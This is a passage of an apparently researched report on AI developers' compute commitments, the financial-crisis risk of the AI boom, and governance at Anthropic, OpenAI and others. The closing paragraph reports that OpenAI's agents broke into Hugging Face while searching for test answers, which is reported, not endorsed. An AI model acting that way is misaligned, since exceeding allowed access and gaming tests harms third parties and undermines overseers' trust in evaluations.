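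To pay these bills, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that some investors can convert into shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes are worth more, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Its everyday business roughly breaks even. Rijo puts its operating profit at $974 million in the second quarter, before the loss of $567 million in the third.

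### How long the money would last

If $800 billion were spent evenly over ten years, the spending would be about $6.7 billion a month. At that rate, the $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June would last about 20 months if the company stopped all sales.

If the developer paused only training, it would still have sales to customers, which were $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month. If sales continued at that rate, the shortfall would be $1.0 billion a month and the money would last 11 years, longer than the payments would continue.

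This second answer is too optimistic, because the actual payments are much higher in 2028 than in 2035 and Anthropic has other costs. Its operating costs other than compute, such as salaries, marketing and fees to resellers, were about $8.0 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1.3 billion a month. Some of that may be pay in shares, which uses no cash.

The calculation also leaves out the money from the stock market listing. Anthropic expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times, and its business partners bought another $26 billion of shares. Together these add about $105 billion before fees. The table shows how much each change matters, with the scheduled payments starting in October 2026:

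| | Money held in June 2026 | With the listing money |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, even payments | 20 months | 36 months |
| No sales, scheduled payments | 18 months | 29 months |
| Third-quarter sales, even payments | All ten years | All ten years |
| Third-quarter sales, scheduled payments, other costs of $1.3 billion a month | 33 months | Beyond 2030 |

In the last case, Anthropic would have only about $6 billion left at the end of 2030. After that, its payments would fall below its sales. But sales probably wouldn't stay level for four years without a new model, so the bottom row is a better guide to a pause of months than to one of years.

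Anthropic could reduce its bills by cancelling the SpaceXAI contract, but the 90 days' notice alone would cost about $9 billion at the full rate. It is unclear how much of the $900.9 billion Anthropic can cancel.

From October 2027, Anthropic's scheduled payments and other costs come to about $11.1 billion a month, roughly twice its average monthly sales in the third quarter. Even without a pause, it has to grow to cover them. That may not be difficult, since its quarterly revenue had just risen from $11 billion to $17 billion, but a long pause in training could prevent it.

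### Stopping training, withholding a model and stopping sales

Anthropic owes the same amount for its chips whether it uses them or leaves them idle, so a pause in training would not increase its compute bill or save it much money. A developer that rented its chips by the month could return them and stop paying. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If the same share applies to the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, stopping all of that work for a year would leave about $47 billion of capacity idle.

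Anthropic could use some of that capacity to serve customers. It uses a single pool of compute for all its work, and it told investors that customers want more than it can supply. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit. If it had been training less, it could have done some of that work on its own chips, so the first months of a pause might save money.

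The sales needed to fill the idle capacity are large but conceivable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, and had $16.3 billion in sales. A 36% increase in sales would therefore have covered that cost, before any extra fees to resellers.

Customers will only buy the extra capacity if they still want the models that run on it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter. The research institute Epoch AI finds that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. After a six-month pause, Anthropic might have to sell its spare capacity cheaply. If every developer paused training together, none would fall behind the others, but they would all have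 spare capacity to sell at the same time, so prices would probably fall.

Withholding a finished model costs more than delaying its training, since the developer has already paid to build it and gets no sales from it. Many customers would keep using the previous model, so the loss is smaller than one might infer from the 80% figure. If Anthropic released nothing new for a year and its sales fell by 5% every month, it would lose about $16 billion compared with level sales, or roughly 15% of what it raised in the listing. Nobody knows the real rate of decline, and Anthropic would also lose the growth it had been counting on.

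Anthropic delayed one training run for more than a month to improve its security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A developer can therefore afford a short pause in training, although Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

Stopping sales is by far the most expensive choice. Anthropic would immediately lose about $5.7 billion a month in sales, and many customers might never come back, since many have no long-term contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future services in June 2026. That is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

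### Can Anthropic get out of its contracts?

If Anthropic decided to pause training for safety reasons, it could end its commitments to SpaceXAI with 90 days' notice once the initial periods had ended. The other exits Tom's Hardware lists apply only if there is a default, or if a supplier breaks its terms or fails to deliver. The full contracts may contain suspension terms that a summary leaves out. If they don't, Anthropic would have to keep paying its other suppliers or persuade them to wait.

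Some suppliers have good reason to be patient. At the offer price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. That is more than the $110 billion minimum, so Amazon could lose more by bankrupting Anthropic than by letting it pay later. While compute is scarce, Amazon could also rent the idle capacity to other customers. The lenders behind the Broadcom leases have less reason to be flexible, because a higher share price does not increase what Anthropic owes them. An industry-wide pause in training would make negotiations harder, because fewer other customers would want the chips.

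Financing terms also put pressure on Anthropic to grow. Lenders often set conditions, called covenants, such as a minimum level of revenue. A borrower that breaks one may have to pay more or repay early. The higher rate on Broadcom's notes has a similar effect, but a pause in training would trigger it only if sales fell far enough. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each tied to a target for computing capacity, so Anthropic might not receive all the money if it stopped expanding. Anthropic warns in the filing that slower growth could increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

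Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Contracts sized that way would leave plenty of room for a pause in training, but Anthropic signed most of its contracts after he said this. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by June 2026. It then signed about $245 billion more, including leases. His remark is therefore weak evidence about how much room the company has now.

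The contracts force Anthropic to find a great deal of revenue by 2028, though they do not force it to train a new model in any particular month. If its managers think only new models can bring in that revenue, they have a strong financial reason to keep training. The pressure would be much weaker if existing models kept selling well.

OpenAI may have less room to pause training, although the evidence about its finances is much thinner. Mint reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, though some of that may not be under contract. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $150 billion a year. According to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that it expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. Even the higher figure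 is less than half of the average yearly spending. If most of the spending is binding, OpenAI would need new money from investors to get through a long pause in training, with no new model to show them.

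## Could the AI boom cause a financial crisis, and would that make AI safer or more dangerous?

A crash in AI investment could plausibly cause a recession. A banking collapse on the scale of 2008 looks less likely, because large technology companies and investment funds would bear most of the losses visible so far. Past investment busts suggest that a crash would slow AI development for a few years, but they give little reason to expect AI to be safer afterwards.

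### How much has the AI industry borrowed?

In the autumn 2026 survey for the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), 87% of market contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Mint (2026) reports 23 respondents, so 87% is about 20 people. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) says their worries included cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that leads to a wider fall in markets. The survey counts how many people named a risk, not how likely they thought it was.

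Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's findings. Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of the investment-grade debt (debt that ratings agencies consider fairly safe) that companies outside finance issue, up from less than 6% in 2023.

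The Bank of England's comparable figure is only about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds. That figure covers hyperscalers, the few companies that own and run very large data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon, but leaves out chipmakers and other data-centre operators. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

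Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their building from their own earnings. This year, most of them spent more on AI infrastructure than their operations brought in, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish account of the European Central Bank (ECB)'s latest findings. They also have large off-balance-sheet obligations. The totals differ because the central banks count different things:

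| Central bank | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Guarantees and contract commitments of seven large technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $2 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | The same companies' leases that have not yet started | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | The same companies' debt on their balance sheets | Under $1 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet obligations together | Over $4 trillion |
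| European Central Bank | Large technology companies' off-balance-sheet obligations alone, mid-2026 | Over $4 trillion |

The Fed's figures come from Mint, the Bank of England's from 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* and the ECB's from Realtid. The Fed's three amounts total roughly $4 trillion, which is close to the Bank of England's figure. The ECB's estimate is about $1 trillion higher on a like-for-like basis, presumably because it covers more companies or more kinds of contract.

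These totals are not forecasts of losses, because a hyperscaler gets the use of a data centre in return for its rent, and a guarantor pays only if the customer defaults.

The largest US banking groups have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total covers large technology firms and utilities as well as data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles and companies set up to hold computing equipment. A loan to an established utility is usually much safer than a loan to a new data-centre developer.

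Euro area banks have far less at stake. By June they had promised €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, with €11 billion of it not yet used, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. Private credit is the largest gap in the figures. 第一财经 notes that substantial private deals make the industry's total debt harder to measure.

### Amazon's deal with Anthropic

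Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows how circular financing works. If Amazon pays one of the $5 billion installments it has offered and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's data centres, Amazon gets its cash back and has $5 billion more in revenue and a larger investment in Anthropic. Investors who see the revenue may conclude that demand for AI is growing and pay more for both companies' shares, although no outside customer has spent anything.

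The financing is only partly circular, however. Amazon's investments of up to $33 billion could cover at most 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it. The rest must come from other investors and customers. Most of the customers' demand is probably real, though some customers may be start-ups that are also spending investors' money. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

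Suppliers also guarantee their customers' debts. Chipmakers often promise lenders that AI chips will keep a minimum resale value, as Broadcom did for the equipment that Anthropic leases. Nvidia's support lets thinly funded cloud companies borrow on attractive terms, according to a commentary in Capital Ethiopia (2026). Schroeder reports that the Fed sees an advantage in such links, since the largest firms could absorb losses that would ruin a small one. But the Fed also warned that the largest firms' exposure could be "substantially larger" than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

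Some telecoms suppliers suffered badly from similar arrangements. In 1998 Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend the start-up Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent lost a customer as well as much of the money. Amazon and Google are much more profitable than Lucent was, so they could survive bigger losses, but the smaller companies that depend on their support might not.

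### If AI disappoints

A crisis would start with AI companies earning too little to pay for their computing power. The consulting firm Bain, cited by Capital Ethiopia, estimates that paying for the computing power the industry expects to need by 2030 will take about $2 trillion in new annual revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together were on course for sales of about $138 billion a year by the end of 2026. To reach $2 trillion by themselves, they would have to nearly double their sales every year for four years. Anthropic has recently grown faster than that, but it would have to keep doing so as it became much larger. Hyperscalers also sell AI services, so the two companies wouldn't have to earn the full amount.

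Lenders to AI companies could also lose money even if the technology works well. If cheap models became nearly as good as the best ones, customers would benefit, but developers would earn less from each customer.

Next, some borrowers would fail to refinance. Many companies repay a large loan by taking out a new one, which works only while lenders are confident. Suppose a data-centre company must repay $10 billion in 2028 on a site that was worth $14 billion when it borrowed. If the site is worth $9 billion by then and lenders will lend 70% of its value, the new loan is $6.3 billion. The company must find the other $3.7 billion or default.

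The ratings agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans maturing between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. After a recent market fall, some lenders became reluctant to take on more AI debt and some companies shelved bond offerings. Realtid adds that much of the debt will outlast the useful life of the chips it paid for.

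Defaults would then cost the guarantors money. Lenders would seize chips and sell them, and many simultaneous sales would push prices down. Suppose a chipmaker has guaranteed that the chips behind $50 billion of loans will sell for at least 70% of the debt. If they sell for 40%, it must pay $15 billion. It would probably have to pay just as its customers stopped ordering new chips, because the same fall in demand would cause both.

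If share prices fell, investment funds that had borrowed to buy shares would have to sell some of them. For example, a fund with $10 billion of its own money and $20 billion of loans can hold $30 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $27 billion of shares and $7 billion of its own money. To get back to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it must sell $6 billion of shares, more than a fifth of what it has left. Such sales lower prices further, which hurts other funds and may force them to sell too. In July 2026 the American hedge fund Situational Awareness shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion after its leveraged bets on AI went wrong, according to Realtid.

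Finally, credit could become scarce for borrowers with no connection to AI. Banks that have lost money usually lend less. Euro area banks also rely increasingly on investment funds and other non-banks for funding, and American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of those non-banks' shareholdings. Households that lost savings would probably also spend less.

A small version of this happened in November 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week and then recovered some of it, according to 世界新聞網. The Bank of England thought hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but it saw little effect on other markets. But major share indices fell only about 4% to 6% over three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, so this episode is weak evidence about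 a crash ten times as large.

In the dot-com bust, the Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was short and few banks failed. Companies had financed much of that boom by selling shares, and a falling share price does not put a company in default. In 2008, by contrast, heavily indebted banks and households made the losses much worse. Realtid reports that the ECB has compared AI companies' rapid move into debt with both episodes but does not call AI a bubble.

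Banks appear better prepared than they were in 2008. Losing a tenth of their AI exposure would cost the largest US banking groups about $100 billion, while American banks have recently earned more than $250 billion a year. US household debt is also below its historical median relative to the economy. The Bank of England was confident enough to propose lower capital requirements for British lenders on the day it published its warning about AI, according to Business Standard. Private credit and hedge funds remain the main reason for doubt, because regulators know less about who has lent to them and on what terms.

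### If AI succeeds quickly

Rapid success could also cause a financial crisis. Fed Governor Michael Barr has described a "jobless boom", in which companies quickly adopt AI to replace workers. According to National Mortgage News, his speech linked this case mainly to social and labour-market problems, and linked losses for lenders to the case where AI disappoints. But lenders also depend on borrowers' wages. American households owe more than $18 trillion, several times the obligations in the table above, and most of it is mortgage debt.

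A couple who each earn $4,000 a month and pay $2,500 a month on their mortgage spend 31% of their income on it. If one of them loses their job, that rises to 63%. Lenders usually protect themselves by lending to people in many places, and they treat well-paid office workers as especially safe. That protection would fail if AI replaced accountants and programmers in every city at the same time. No bank has been through such an event, so any estimate of the losses would be a guess.

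AI could also displace companies that have borrowed. Private-credit funds have lent heavily to software firms, whose customers may stop paying for a product if an AI system can write a substitute.

Interest rates would probably rise as well. Companies would want to borrow more for profitable AI projects, and people who expected to be richer would have less reason to save. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may already be pushing up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Higher rates reduce the market value of existing bonds. A 30-year bond that pays 4% a year would lose just over a quarter of its value if the market rate rose to 6%. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after losses of this kind frightened its depositors.

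Governments would face higher borrowing costs when they might need to support people who had lost their jobs. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for governments or other businesses to borrow. But by November, ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić was warning that AI companies could compete with governments for capital, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*.

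The world could become much richer in this scenario and still have a crisis, because the people who gained would often not be the ones who owed money. If a programmer lost their job and stopped paying their mortgage, the bank could not collect the payments from Nvidia's shareholders. A pension fund that owned shares in the whole market would have some protection, since its AI shares would rise as others fell, but a regional bank that had lent to office workers and owners of office buildings would have very little.

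The two kinds of crisis could happen together. If AI became very capable and very cheap, workers could lose their incomes while developers earned too little to repay their debts. Investors in British railways had a similar experience in the 1840s, when railways transformed transport but their shares fell by about two thirds from the peak.

### AI inside the financial system

Banks and funds also use AI. According to Mint, the Fed is concerned that trading systems built on similar models could respond to news in the same way and all sell at once. Human traders copy one another too, but automated systems can do it faster. AI could plausibly make a crash worse this way, though the central banks have not yet attributed a major crash to it.

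The evidence for cyber risk is stronger. In the Fed's survey, 43% of contacts named cyberattacks as a risk, up from 20% in the spring. The Bank of England pointed to recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling AI agents. It also pointed to open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easier to remove. An attack on a payment system could stop solvent companies from paying their bills. Many banks also depend on the same few technology suppliers. Milliken and Seers write in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed the danger of relying on one provider.

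### Would a crash slow AI development?

A crash would probably slow AI development, though perhaps not immediately. In the British railway boom, share prices peaked in 1845 but spending on construction peaked in 1847. Shareholders had paid only a deposit on many shares and still owed the rest, so companies could keep building after investors lost enthusiasm. Compute commitments could have a similar effect, since Anthropic must pay most of its suppliers even if it doesn't use the capacity.

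Railway construction fell much faster in the United States after the panic of 1873, when the bank financing the Northern Pacific failed. Railways laid about three quarters less new track in 1875 than at the peak a few years earlier, but built more than ever in the 1880s. After the dot-com crash, internet traffic kept growing, partly because the fibre-optic cable was already in the ground and new owners could buy it cheaply.

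AI chips lose their value much sooner than cable does, so cheap leftover chips would help new developers for a shorter time. They could still reach companies that could not afford them before, including careless ones.

A crash would affect all the developers that depend on outside investors, so, as with the common rule in Gan's model of racing, none of them would have to slow down alone. But nobody would choose when the slowdown started or which work stopped. The work that stopped could include safety research, and in Gan's model delay reduces the danger only because that research continues. Developers with rich parent companies or government support might also carry on while others stopped.

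### What would happen to ownership and safety budgets?

Past busts are good evidence that an AI bust would concentrate ownership. After many American railways went bankrupt in the 1890s, bankers reorganised and merged them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track. After the telecoms bust, Verizon bought MCI, the company that emerged from WorldCom's bankruptcy. In AI, the likely buyers are the hyperscalers, which own the data centres and already hold large stakes in developers.

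Concentration would give a few owners more power, but it might reduce racing. In Gan's model, three racing developers require a reduction in hazard of about 8.3% before they accept another month of delay. Two require only about 4.3%, which makes them less dangerous. But a crash could also change the prize for leading, if investors became willing to fund only the leader. If that prize rose from half of the industry's final value to 90%, two developers would require about 7.3%, and most of the benefit of having fewer developers would disappear. The 90% is an assumption, and nobody knows how a crash would change the prize.

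Railways also provide evidence that companies short of money spend less on safety. In 1893, the year a depression began, an American law required railways to fit automatic couplers and power brakes by 1898. The railways later asked for more time, and the regulator gave them until 1900. In the 1970s, Penn Central and other bankrupt or struggling railways put off repairing their track, and derailments increased.

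AI developers might behave the same way, though there is no direct evidence yet. Safety research seldom brings in money immediately, so it could be cut early. A developer that needed cash would also have more reason to release a finished model before testing it thoroughly. But training larger models is so expensive that managers might cut that first and keep the much cheaper safety staff.

Safety researchers outside the AI companies depend partly on donors, whose wealth can disappear in a crash. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund could no longer pay many of the grants it had promised, including some for AI safety. A fall in AI shares could do more damage, because some large donors to AI safety have much of their wealth in AI companies.

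A crash might also help safety by making new laws easier to pass. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002. But that law tightened the rules on company accounts, to deal with the accounting frauds that had cost investors money. After an AI crash, legislators might similarly require companies to disclose their guarantees and leases while doing little about dangerous models.

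### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Governments do not always rescue important technology companies. During the telecoms bust, the United States let WorldCom go bankrupt, and the company's network kept running while a court reorganised its debts. A frontier AI developer could also keep serving customers during bankruptcy, but its trained models would be among the most valuable assets its creditors could sell, and the buyer might care less about safety than the original owners did.

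Governments have some power over such sales. After Global Crossing, which had a worldwide fibre-optic network, went bankrupt in 2002, a Hong Kong company tried to buy a large stake in it but withdrew in 2003 when American officials raised security concerns. A Singaporean company took control instead and accepted security conditions. Officials could also impose conditions on the sale of an AI model, if they acted before somebody copied it.

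Governments are more likely to rescue a failing AI company if they think that AI is essential to national security or that the company's failure would bring down lenders. A rescue could make AI safer, because the government could demand inspections or limits on training in return for the money. But the government would also need the company to earn enough to repay taxpayers, so it might be reluctant to restrict the company's most profitable work.

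American railways provide a partial test of the claim that a rescue gives a government a stake in a company's profits. In 1976 the government combined Penn Central and several other bankrupt railways into Conrail, and it spent more than $7 billion on the rescue. Congress loosened the rules on railway prices and routes in 1980, partly because Conrail and other railways were still struggling. Conrail became profitable, and the government sold it in 1987. Accident rates fell during the same decade, as railways could afford to repair their track. This history supports the claim, but it also shows that profits can pay for safety. The result could be worse for AI if the most profitable work was also the most dangerous.

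## Can companies owned by investors put safety ahead of returns?

Companies owned by investors can legally put safety ahead of returns, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some valuable work for weeks. But almost nobody outside these companies can make them put safety first, and no frontier developer has yet accepted a long pause that cost it a lot of money. The decision usually rests with a few founders or managers, many of whom own a lot of stock.

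### What directors owe shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. Directors in Delaware owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests above their own. Judges rarely overturn a decision that informed directors made in good faith and with no personal stake. Even an ordinary company's board can therefore delay an AI model at a cost of billions of dollars if the directors believe the delay will prevent lawsuits or protect the company's reputation.

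Directors get into legal trouble when they openly give up on shareholders' returns. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, who had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder. They said they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defence to protect a strategy that deliberately did not seek to increase the company's value for shareholders. A board that sells control of an ordinary company for cash must normally seek the best price, even if the highest bidder is careless about safety.

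Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Anthropic's directors could delay a dangerous model even if they expected shareholders to get nothing in return, or accept a lower price to sell the company to a careful buyer. They could also release the model after considering the same facts.

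Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and a thousand people with $2,000 each could meet it. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue over the injury, but not over the company's neglect of its public purpose.

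Even a shareholder who sued would probably lose. Directors meet the legal standard if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A director who balances competing interests badly but honestly will rarely have to pay damages. Public benefit status therefore protects directors who want to be careful but does little to make other directors careful.

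### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's five classes of shares separate ownership from control:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
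| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

A majority of the seven founders directs the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders together own about 10% of the company, so four founders holding perhaps 6% can decide any general shareholder vote, including the election of the other three directors.

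The Long-Term Benefit Trust's five trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but would have to choose directors willing to do so. The trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general and doubts that it is one for AI safety.

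Stockholders can also overrule the trust. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this would take a supermajority, and that the required majority would grow over time. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the supermajority clause as a reason to doubt that the trust had real power.

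On thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This arrangement probably makes it harder for outside investors to remove the trust for the sake of profit. But the trust cannot restrain the founders for long if the employees agree with them.

The founders' control has no fixed end date. According to International Business Times, if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without compensation. The founders would therefore keep their votes for at least 540 days after the departures. KSL reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would still choose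 most of the directors.

### What investors paid for shares with little control

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Anthropic warned in its filing that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors still bought about 980 million shares at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The stock closed its first day at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price.

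At the closing price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion. Including shares it has promised but not yet issued, the company was valued at $1.8 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that some buyers had considered fair in early October. The Paypers reports that those buyers lowered their estimates after a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares, which suggests that governance was not the main reason. The listing shows that investors will fund a company they cannot control, though some may have bought because they do not expect it to make large sacrifices.

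The founders do not need shareholders' votes, but their wealth still depends on the share price. They sold about 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), for what would have been roughly $1.9 billion. Their remaining stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion on paper. They cannot sell most of those shares for up to a year.

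The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they personally stand to lose. Some pressure remains, because a higher share price also means more money for the charities.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its own staff

OpenAI's board had more formal independence in 2023 than Anthropic's has now. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On November 17 they dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned five days later, and two of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

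Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on Altman's dismissal. It did supply OpenAI's computing power, and it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the dismissal put in doubt. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and these employees. The directors had the legal right to refuse to reinstate him, but they might have been left with hardly any staff.

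It is hard to tell how much the employees' shares mattered. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. The episode is good evidence that employees and a supplier can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that they would fight a board that had found a dangerous model and could explain the danger.

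Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, told worried customers and investors that the same thing could not happen there. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a repeat. Anthropic's directors answer to shareholders as well as to a mission, so they may be less likely to surprise investors. But its employees, like OpenAI's, could leave for a rival or for one of its cloud suppliers.

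OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.

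The attorneys general of Delaware and California set further conditions before allowing the restructuring. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's three-way balance. The attorneys general also supervise the foundation as a charity, so a public official can intervene if it neglects its purpose. By contrast, the 2023 terms of Anthropic's trust left enforcement to the company and groups of long-standing stockholders.

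The foundation's weakness is that it depends on OpenAI's success, because its stake in the company funds its charitable work. Its board also began with almost the same members as the company's. And it cannot stop employees from leaving, so they could again threaten to quit to reverse a board decision, as they did in 2023.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable protection for a public purpose. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. These founders could accept lower profits for the sake of safety, and other shareholders could not outvote them. They could also ignore shareholders who want more caution. Meta resisted shareholder proposals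 on children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times.

| Company | What directors must weigh | Who chooses most directors | Does that person or body gain from growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Returns, people affected and the public purpose | The trust, which founders and employees can overrule | The trustees do not, but founders and employees do |
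| OpenAI | The same, but only the mission on safety questions | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, through its stake |
| Google | Mainly returns | Page and Brin | Yes |
| Meta | Mainly returns | Zuckerberg | Yes |
| xAI | Mainly returns | Musk | Yes |

### Anthropic weakens its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

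A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may reach dangerous capabilities first. In Gan's racing model, a developer that slows down alone still reduces the danger, but Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful, which leaves out the main reason for Anthropic's worry.

If every developer adopted the new condition and the leaders were about level, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause. A developer would be most likely to race when its rivals were closest, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

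Competition prompted this change. Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the trust. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, so the episode did not test the trust's full powers. But it shows that Anthropic could withdraw its most expensive safety promise without asking anyone outside the company. The change cost Anthropic nothing immediately and could save it a great deal of money later.

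### The pauses of summer 2026

Most of the pauses that followed came after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

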